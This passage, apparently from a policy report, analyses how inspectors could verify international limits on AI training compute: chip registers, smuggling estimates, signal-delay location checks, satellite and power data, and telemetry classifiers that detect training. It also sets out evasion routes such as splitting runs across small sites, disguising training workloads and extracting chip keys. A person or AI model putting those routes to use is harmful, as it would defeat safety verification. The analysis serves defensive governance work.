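At that rate it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, in 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours. If the operator used only 1 per cent of the chips, those 1,000 chips would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and the other 99,000 could continue permitted work. In either case the register would be correct throughout. The draft treaty requires states to update it only every 90 days, so the operator could start and finish the run between two updates.

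Over a year, the whole data centre could perform about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP, enough for more than 1,200 runs of the banned size, so this upper limit rules out almost nothing. The equivalent calculation for research reactors is much more useful to nuclear inspectors because most of those reactors fall below the 25-megawatt threshold. Large AI data centres are far above any equivalent threshold.

For small owners the ceiling is informative. Turned round, the formula gives the number of chips that a run of a given size needs:

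chips = computation ÷ (speed × utilisation × time)

To perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, an owner needs about 80 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, or 32 if they could run at full speed all year. An inspector should use the figure of 32, because the count doesn't measure utilisation and a cheating owner would have reason to understate it. Shavit, who also assumes full speed, calculates that 10 H100s could have trained OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 in a year. A run of 1.27×10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4,000 of them. So if an owner has only 1,000 H100s and the count is complete, inspectors can be sure that the owner did not complete that larger run alone within the year, but they can't rule out a run the size of GPT-3's.

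This ceiling applies only to an owner acting alone. Shavit warns that several owners could each contribute a small share of their chips to one run, and that a government could force its companies to do so. The relevant ceiling is then that of the whole group, which may be a country.

The speed in the formula also varies with the number format, so an inspector has to know whether the limit refers to 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Inspectors could lower the ceiling by subtracting permitted work they have verified, which is the idea behind compute accounting, but the chip count supplies only the starting figure.

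A count also gives inspectors a list from which to draw a random sample. Shavit proposes that software built into each chip should occasionally save a record of the weights in its memory, and that inspectors should visit randomly selected chips to read these records. The inspector first checks that the chip's serial number matches the register, which shows that the owner has not secretly sold it. The inspector then reads the records, which are the only part of the check that could reveal a forbidden run. Shavit estimates that, with a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOP and an owner of 100,000 chips, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that used at least twice the threshold, within 30 days of its end. The scheme would fail without a good count, because the owner could leave the chips used for the run off the list.

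### Which rules a count can verify

A perfect chip count can verify a limit on what people own, but not a limit on what they do with it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cap on the computing power that any one actor may own. Inspectors can verify this cap without checking use, by asking for declarations of ownership and then making sure that nobody has hidden clusters.

| Rule | What inspectors have to establish | Is a perfect count enough? |
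|---|---|---|
| No owner may hold more than a set number of chips | How many chips each owner has | Yes |
| No cluster may exceed a set size | How many chips there are at each site | Yes, if the whole site is below the limit |
| No training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP | What the chips computed | Only for owners with very few chips |
| Developers must give notice of large runs | Whether a large run has started | No |
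| Developers must test models for dangerous abilities | Which model the developer tested, and with what result | No |
| Nobody may do research on better training methods | What researchers are trying out | No |

Some of the best-known arms control agreements had rules that a count could verify. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited the number and types of missiles and other nuclear weapons that each side had ready to use. According to Baker, they verified some of these treaties with satellites alone. Under others, they also exchanged lists of weapons and inspected each other's bases, mostly by simple measurement. The mere presence of a missile over the limit was a violation. Treaties against nuclear testing restrict an act, so counting warheads would not show whether anyone had tested one. Countries instead verify these treaties with a network of about 300 stations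 that detect explosions and sample the air. A limit on training also restricts an act, but a training run makes no noise that a distant station could pick up.

The ban on large clusters is less secure than the table suggests. Inspectors can confirm that no site holds more chips than the rule allows, but that does not rule out the large training runs the rule is meant to prevent. Scher and Thiergart expect improvements in distributed training, in which several separate groups of chips work on one model, to let sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together while every site stays within the limit.

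A chip count cannot show whether a developer honestly ran a required test for dangerous abilities, which might use only a small part of its hardware. Scher and Thiergart say that one of the main difficulties is making sure the developer tests the right model. A chip count also cannot show whether a model is being trained for a prohibited purpose. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit needs the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two may differ only in their code and data.

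Restrictions on research are the hardest to verify by counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett of the new algorithms used in two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these algorithms with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, which is half the size at which the draft treaty would require anyone to register a cluster. Scher describes separate methods for checking what declared chips are used for, such as reviewing training code for new techniques and restricting chips to approved models.

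A chip count alone could limit training if the cap on chips were very low. With no more than 31 chips of the kind in the example, an owner could not reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year even at full speed. But this cap would also forbid almost every commercial use of AI that runs on large data centres, and owners could still pool their chips. A government that wants to keep those uses has to let companies hold enough chips to exceed the training limit.

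### Anthropic's delayed training run

A current commitment shows the difficulty. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had put off pretraining its next model, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that Amodei would extend it if needed, and that he wants the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Pretraining is now due to start in January instead of November.

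Anthropic's commitment to delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January is voluntary, and no inspectorate counts its chips. Even if one did, and its count was perfect, the register for December would look the same if pretraining had started in November as planned. Anthropic has not switched its chips off. As Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company's existing models remain available, and it needs chips to run them.

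When StanislavKrym posted the passage on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether there was any way to know that the delay was real. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be about to use the same computing for post-training, the later stages that refine a pretrained model. Another commenter replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Neither commenter has evidence about what Anthropic is doing, but the second is right that employees could provide it. Anyone who could read the company's job schedules would also know.

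Amodei writes that Anthropic is working with embedded outside evaluators, who have access similar to that of employees. They could plausibly check whether a large pretraining job was running in December. To confirm a delay, they would also need internal documents showing what the company had planned for November, because the chips would not record those plans.

The essay contains a second promise that a chip count is even less able to check. Lotz reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. During those two weeks the company could use the same chips and model for other purposes, so an inspector would have to know the subject of the work to tell whether the company had kept its promise.

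### Counting the cables as well

Inspectors could supplement a chip count by recording how the chips are connected and certifying that the layout is unsuitable for large training runs. Chips that train a model together have to exchange much more data than chips that run a finished model, so slow links between groups of chips would obstruct training more than inference. Baker and colleagues mention a related idea, locking chips into fixed sets that are impractical for training. If the hardware could not do prohibited training, inspectors would not have to monitor what it was running.

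This proposal is reasonable, but it requires inspectors to check how the equipment is arranged as well as how much there is, so a count is no longer enough. An operator can change the arrangement without moving chips to another site, by adding cables or replacing a switch, and the chip count will stay the same. Inspectors would need some way to be sure that the layout they certified in March was still in place in April, such as seals, cameras or repeated visits. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with the design of a plant, which is why they keep going back to check it. Shavit suggests restricted connections for chips that owners want to exempt from monitoring, but leaves open how inspectors could confirm afterwards which connections the chips had used.

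The information is also more sensitive than a chip count. According to Daley, a monitor checking that a training run had stayed below a threshold might want to know the inventory, how the chips are interconnected, their utilisation, the network traffic and the workload itself. That access could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which facilities do national security work. Recording the layout would reveal less than reading the workload, but a state that would agree to a list of serial numbers might still refuse to have the layout recorded.

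A restricted layout also leaves each group of chips able to train on its own. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and slow links to everything else. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, such a group would take about 23 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for further training of existing models, and about 226 days to reach 10²⁴. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take it more than 60 years, so the restriction is much better at preventing runs of that size than at enforcing the treaty's low limits.

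Scher and Thiergart recommend early work on chips that can only run finished models. If such chips existed and nobody could convert them, counting them would come close to being enough, because an inspector could tell from the chip type in the register that they could not train a model. Inspectors would have to verify that the design prevented training, and they would still have to deal with the general-purpose chips that companies already own.

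## How chips reach hidden sites and how that can be detected

No real chip count would be perfect. Some owners would never declare chips that they already held when the agreement began or that they bought from smugglers. Others would declare their chips and then move them, or keep extra chips in an unregistered room of a declared data centre.

Inspectors can notice that a declared chip has been removed because its serial number is still in the register. An undeclared chip was never in the register, so they have to find it by comparing the register with other records, such as the manufacturer's sales, or by coming across the chip itself. If the chip is in an undeclared room of a declared data centre, inspectors can already enter the building, but satellite images help less because any data centre is hot and uses a lot of power.

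### Evidence from export controls

The best evidence about hidden chips comes from smuggling that evades American export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have taken them there through other countries. This differs somewhat from hiding chips from a treaty, because the United States keeps no register of who holds each chip, and a smuggled chip in China would count as hidden under a treaty only if its new owner failed to declare it. But the smuggling cases show how chips leave the places where their sellers think they are, and how long it can take anyone to notice.

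In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that American companies design most of these chips but have them made abroad, where American police have less reach. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and a smuggler can intervene at each sale.

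The largest criminal case concerns the server maker Super Micro. American prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which passed them on to China. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly states only that servers worth $510 million arrived there, but it also alleges that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. The front company allegedly had nowhere near enough space to store or use what it was buying, which an inspector visiting its premises could have seen.

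The other large case, which is still unresolved, involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained. Nuclear inspectors use the same subtraction to calculate material unaccounted for, and in both cases a gap doesn't prove diversion. The missing chips may be in China, but they could also be in storage or at sites that Nvidia's staff did not catalogue.

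According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat who attended the interview, said Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public charges against anyone as of 1 December. After a Senate hearing on 3 December, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that Huang had not answered the most important question, how many chips had been diverted.

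Public records reveal only a small part of the trade. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (*Covert Compute*, 2026). They were worth about $13.4 million, or roughly 0.5% of the value in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, and says its total is almost certainly too low.

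### The estimate of over 450,000 chips

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but doesn't name the source. The figure is close to two published estimates, Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips for those two years and the 452,000 H100-equivalents estimated by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. Epoch's is the more likely source, because Tavenner refers to the number of chips and Zakaria's estimate of that was only 378,000. Feldgoise also mentions Epoch's model in the interview.

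The table gives the medians that Epoch compares, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The 2024 estimate is by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

| Estimate | Years covered | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
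| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, neither of which is known well. Part of their evidence was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS 2025). Sellers' advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Zakaria projected their 2024 figure into 2025, so his estimate has most of the same uncertainty.

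Epoch combined two estimates of how many AI chips were smuggled into China. The first works from the supply side, starting with a list of alleged cases that totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived in China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second starts from the Chinese market and uses the CNAS method with newer data, plus an allowance for buyers who don't go through dealers. It gave about 700,000.

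The supply-side figure depends mainly on what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists have discovered. Epoch's central guess is about 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China and those cases are a quarter of the total, smugglers have moved 600,000. The total would be 1.5 million if the known cases are 10 per cent of it, and fewer than 190,000 if they are 80 per cent. Epoch says it cannot tell from the evidence which rate is right.

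The three estimates agree fairly well, but all of them use the CNAS model in some way, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. Epoch is also a little inconsistent about the minimum, since it calls a true total above 300,000 H100-equivalents almost certain but starts its 90 per cent range at 290,000. It is safe to say that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but the second digit of any estimate means very little. None of these figures includes chips outside China that Chinese customers rent over the internet.

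Feldgoise says export enforcement aims to disrupt large smuggling rings, since nobody could stop smuggling completely. A treaty with a low training limit could tolerate much less smuggling. One per cent of Epoch's median is 6,600 H100-equivalents. At the speed and utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, a single cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in their draft treaty in less than two days.

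### Finding the chips that already exist

A treaty would have to begin with the chips that companies and governments already own. Scher and Thiergart propose locating these through owners' declarations and physical inspections, locating new chips by monitoring the factories, and then keeping every located chip under observation. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, predicts that governments would find a very large percentage of existing chips when the agreement starts, which would leave a cheat with few to hide.

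If governments found 99 per cent of the world's AI chips, they would still be missing about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. Many of the missing chips would be broken, or in ordinary workplaces with too few chips to need registering, and no single owner would have them all. But a state that meant to cheat could start collecting chips before it signed an agreement.

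Inspectors can use manufacturers' records to estimate the largest number of chips that could be hidden. They would subtract the registered chips, and those that owners can prove they destroyed, from the number made. This estimate wouldn't show where any hidden chips are or who has them. Sales records for the first buyer are usually good, but each resale makes the chips harder to trace.

Smuggled chips are harder to count because their owners would have to reveal that they had them. According to Epoch, selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, but listing them in a register that American inspectors can read would help the inspectors trace the smugglers. Governments could get more honest declarations by promising not to use them to prosecute anyone, though this would excuse past smuggling.

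### Physical counts and cameras

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately, provided each one lets foreign inspectors in.

An inspector could detect missing chips without checking every one, by picking serial numbers at random from the register and asking to see those chips. If a company has moved 500 of its 10,000 chips to a warehouse, the inspector needs to check only about 60 to have a 95 per cent chance of asking for one that isn't there. If the company has moved only 50, the inspector has to check about 580. Diversions that small still matter if the training limit is low.

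The timing of visits is as important for chips as it is at nuclear plants. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require sellers of advanced chips to check where exported chips are, and one permitted method is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the customer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger with no legal training objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced. The criticism is right about the wording, and it matters because an operator who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it.

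Sampling from the register cannot reveal an undeclared room, because the register has no serial numbers for the chips inside. Inspectors have to compare the building with its declared layout, as nuclear inspectors do when they verify a plant's design. They also need the right to enter every part of the site. Before 1991, the IAEA's inspectors did not routinely enter every part of Tuwaitha in Iraq. A power meter on the whole building would also help. With servers and cooling included, an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so a declared cluster of 10,000 should draw around 14 megawatts when fully busy. Another 500 chips in a locked room would add 0.7 megawatts, or 5 per cent. Inspectors could detect this if they knew how busy the declared chips were. Otherwise, lower power use by idle declared chips could hide the increase.

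### Location checks by signal delay

Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay sets a limit on how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

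Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Signals in cables travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, and network equipment adds more delay, so the chip is normally much closer than the limit.

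A quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away, because a busy network can delay a signal from the next street. Inspectors therefore need a trusted server reasonably close to every place where chips are supposed to be. Even then, the check can show that a chip is in the right region but not the right building, so it would not reveal a move across town or into an undeclared room.

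CSET compared signal-delay checks with physical, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and other ways of locating a chip, including satellite positioning. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met CSET's requirement that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise and his colleagues then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any of them.

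CSET's Feldgoise cautions that delay checks have serious limitations. He says they would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He would keep physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. The comparison per dollar suits export control better than a treaty, because an agency with a small budget wants to find as many smuggled chips as it can, whereas treaty inspectors need a high chance of finding any group of chips large enough to break the training limit.

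Anyone who extracted a chip's key could defeat the location check by making the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart identify this as the main security problem. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

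Older chips are a larger gap. Robi Rahman, also at MIRI, notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) that existing hardware lacks such checks and that manufacturers can add them later only to chips with suitable firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip). The Chip Security Act would have a similar gap. In the version that Rehman quotes, the requirement would begin up to a year after the bill became law and apply to chips exported or transferred from then on, so it would not cover chips already abroad unless someone moved them again. In mid-November 2026, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation.

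The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats this from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, so the evidence for its private view is Foster's account.

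Inspectors would also have to interpret chips that stop replying. Rahman argues that if many stopped at once, the authorities would know that something was wrong. A few silent chips would not be evidence of diversion, though, because chips often fail. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a language model on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day. To stop owners from reporting healthy chips as broken, inspectors would need to examine failed chips or see proof of their destruction.

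Investigators sometimes track the shipment instead of the chip. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices into shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert. The devices can reveal a route, but only for shipments investigators already suspect.

### Satellite images and power data

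If inspectors can't find the chips, they can look for the building that houses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst can see in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. A large data centre has one or more very big halls, often with pale, flat roofs, and rows of backup generators beside them. Its cooling towers look like clusters of large circular fans, and there may be an electrical substation nearby. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

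A series of images can also show when construction began and how fast it is going. Images cannot show the chips, and FAS cites earlier researchers who doubted that analysts could work out the chips' number, type or power use. FAS argues that images are still good enough for a rough estimate of a site's capacity. Its study deals mainly with sites of 50 to 100 megawatts and above, because smaller data centres may occupy ordinary buildings and have none of these features.

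A hidden data center's heat is harder to disguise than its roof, because almost all the electricity its chips use turns into heat that the operator has to remove. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared images particularly promising for this reason. An infrared image shows only that a building is giving off heat, which many factories also do, so it is most useful for choosing which buildings to investigate.

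Governments can also use electricity data, either from meters that a treaty allows or from intelligence on another country's grid. They can roughly estimate computing from power use. On the assumptions used so far, 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1.01 billion chip-seconds, which at 1.4 kilowatts per chip uses about 390 megawatt-hours. A 140-megawatt data centre uses that much in less than three hours, so Wasil and colleagues think that coarse power measurements may detect only large violations.

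### Following the supply chain

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres but relying mainly on chips, which they expect to give more reliable results. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a banned run may not need one large building. Chips are also more closely tied to AI work, which is what an agreement would restrict. Few companies can make advanced chips, so there are few places to watch.

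The nuclear comparison supports them. Iraq was able to hide its calutrons partly because it had uranium for them that the IAEA had never counted. A state that wanted uncounted AI chips would need a secret advanced chip factory, which is much harder to build than a data centre, or would have to take chips out of the monitored supply. The smuggling into China shows that the present supply chain would not be secure enough. Companies sold the chips through long series of middlemen with little duty to check what happened next, and Megaspeed could buy billions of dollars' worth without an American licence because on paper it was a Singaporean company. According to McGuire, the US government began requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil on 16 November 2026.

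Trade statistics can reveal chip diversion even when individual sales look normal. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although differences in how countries classify and date goods could also explain some of it.

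This method worked because Chinese customs officers had no reason to hide the imports. If the Chinese government were trying to break a treaty, it could change its import figures, as well as the university purchase records in which C4ADS found 56 restricted chips. Governments looking for a violation by another state would have to rely more on records outside that state's control, such as those of foreign suppliers and banks.

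Financial records can help identify buyers that seem unable to use the chips they order. McGuire notes that Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, $33 million in assets, no customers and no experience running data centres. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars and bought chips with the money. This doesn't prove that Megaspeed diverted chips, but a bank or supplier could have asked more questions before the sales.

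### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People who install, repair or guard chips at a hidden site know where it is. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments offer them rewards, legal protection and anonymous ways to report. They also propose regular in-person interviews with staff, because a determined employer might stop employees from contacting inspectors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission runs a similar scheme that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2018 it awarded $83 million to three people who had reported Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' money. The bank had settled that case for $415 million in 2016.

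The chance that someone reports a hidden site rises with the number of people involved and with time. If that chance is 5 per cent each month, the chance of at least one report is 26 per cent after six months and 71 per cent after two years. A short run at a small site would probably finish before anyone reported it. A later report would still let inspectors find the site and the chips, but the developer might already have copied the model.

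Rahman rates whistleblower schemes as highly effective against companies and other private groups but not against states. An employee can report a company to a government, but someone who reports a secret government project has to reach a foreign government and may face prison or worse. Against states, inspectors would depend more on intelligence from other governments, as the IAEA does when it looks for undeclared nuclear plants.

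### How size affects concealment

Rahman argues that a data centre large enough to train one of the most advanced models in a normal time takes up too much space and uses too much power to hide. The table supports this for very large runs, assuming H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each and the same speed and utilisation as earlier.

| H100s at one site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
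|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.7 megawatts | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 36,000 | 50 megawatts | 8 hours | 32 days |

Finishing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month would take a site large enough for analysts to recognise from space. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need a site of less than a megawatt. Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, so the power needed for either run is falling. Rahman's claim is therefore sound for the largest models, but it doesn't help much in enforcing a limit as low as the one his colleagues propose.

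Spreading training over many small sites weakens the claim even for large models, because no single site has to be big enough to stand out.

MIRI responded by adding a memory limit to the draft treaty's registration rule, which had counted only computing speed. Memory also affects how large a model a group of chips can train. The limit is 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, equal to that of 16 H100s. The usual server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes and is below both the speed and memory limits.

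MIRI said in April 2026 that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a very large model across unregistered clusters and force the developer to run five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published in May, keeps the fivefold figure but puts the rise in cost at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. For a state, the extra sites probably matter more than the extra money, since each one needs equipment, electricity and technicians, and finding one can lead inspectors to others.

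Rahman recommends combining the memory limit with other measures and rates how well each would work:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower schemes | High | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections of suspected sites | Medium | Medium |

These are Rahman's judgements, not measured detection rates. He adds financial investigation and ordinary intelligence work, because a large secret run still requires someone to buy many chips. He doesn't recommend capping internet speed, which would burden everyone, or monitoring internet traffic, which he expects to catch almost nobody.

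MIRI concluded that these measures make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. Rahman's ratings support this for a company, but less clearly for a state, since he rates no measure above medium against one. He argues that the measures would work together even though a determined state could defeat any one of them. That is plausible if they fail for different reasons, but the register, the location checks and the memory limit all depend on how many existing chips governments find at the start. Only inspections, informants and intelligence can reveal a chip that was never registered.

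## Telling training apart from permitted work on declared chips

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are computing. The operator's reports aren't enough, because a company running prohibited training could report it as inference. Inspectors can look for signs of training in the chips' power use, memory use and data traffic. They can also slow the links between chips, so that a large training run would take too long to be worth attempting. Both approaches rely on training being physically different from permitted work.

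### What makes training look different

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. During inference, the chips perform a forward pass, in which they combine the tokens in the text with the model's weights, layer by layer, to predict the next token. They then add that token to the text and repeat. A training step also starts with a forward pass, followed by two more phases. In the backward pass, the chips go back through the layers to calculate each weight's gradient, which is a number showing how changing that weight would affect the error in the model's predictions. In the optimiser update, the chips use the gradients to adjust the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that inference has neither a backward pass nor an optimiser update.

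The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). But an inspector who knows only the total energy use, and not how many tokens the chips processed, can't tell a little training from a lot of inference. A more specific sign of training is a brief dip in the chip's power during the optimiser update, which happens because the update mostly moves data in and out of memory.

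Large training runs also have a steady rhythm. Groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text, and after every step they average their gradients before continuing. Thousands of chips therefore calculate together and then exchange data together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, estimate that this cycle repeats about once a second, and the power draw of the whole data centre rises and falls with it. Inference has no such rhythm because servers add and drop users' requests at every step.

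The largest difference is in the traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart work through the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, which Meta trained largely on groups of 128 H100s. At two bytes per gradient, each group has to send and receive about 810 gigabytes per step. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the traffic is

810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB a second in each direction.

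If the same 128 chips served customers instead, they could read about 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes a second, or about 1.5 million times less.

Some permitted work is closer to training than these figures suggest. A model processing a long prompt handles many tokens at once and loads the processor heavily, as training does. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of inference and similar work on one type of chip, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. An inspector therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

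Reinforcement learning narrows the difference much further. The model generates its attempts at tasks through inference, which involves no backward passes and little traffic between groups of chips. If this takes 90 per cent of the computing in a run and the developer gives it to separate chips, nine chips in ten would look as if they were serving customers. An inspector could recognise the run only from the remaining chips or by finding out what happened to the output. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts reinforcement learning as training, so its inspectors would have to detect it, but experiments on monitoring have concentrated on conventional training.

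### Readings from the chips themselves

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether telemetry, the readings Nvidia's chips constantly take of their own condition, can reveal training. They recorded nine signals once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, the amount of memory in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the chip's connection to its host computer. The signals contain no weights, training data or code, and collecting them does not slow the chip. One existing method that reads more detailed counters makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long.

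Researchers made 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They disguised 421 of the training runs as something else. For each 30-second window of readings, they calculated 166 statistics, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to decide whether the chip was training.

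The classifier correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of the windows from runs it had not been trained on. It identified 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others as training. Rahman and Tajdari also trained it on eight chip models and tested it on a ninth, where its accuracy was at least 99.4 per cent.

The researchers produced 20 families of disguised runs over five rounds of testing. In each round, they designed new disguises to defeat the current classifier, then retrained it on examples of them. To estimate how well the classifier would detect a disguise that nobody had anticipated, they left one family at a time out of its training and tested it on that family. It caught 92.2 per cent of these runs on average. It caught between 43 and 87 per cent of runs with the hardest disguises, which the researchers designed after studying its inner workings.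 After training on examples of these disguises too, it caught them all.

The evader therefore has the advantage until inspectors have seen a disguise, after which the inspectors do. Inspectors thus have a strong reason to keep the classifier secret. This would be difficult under a treaty, because a state would probably want to examine any foreign software that monitored its data centres.

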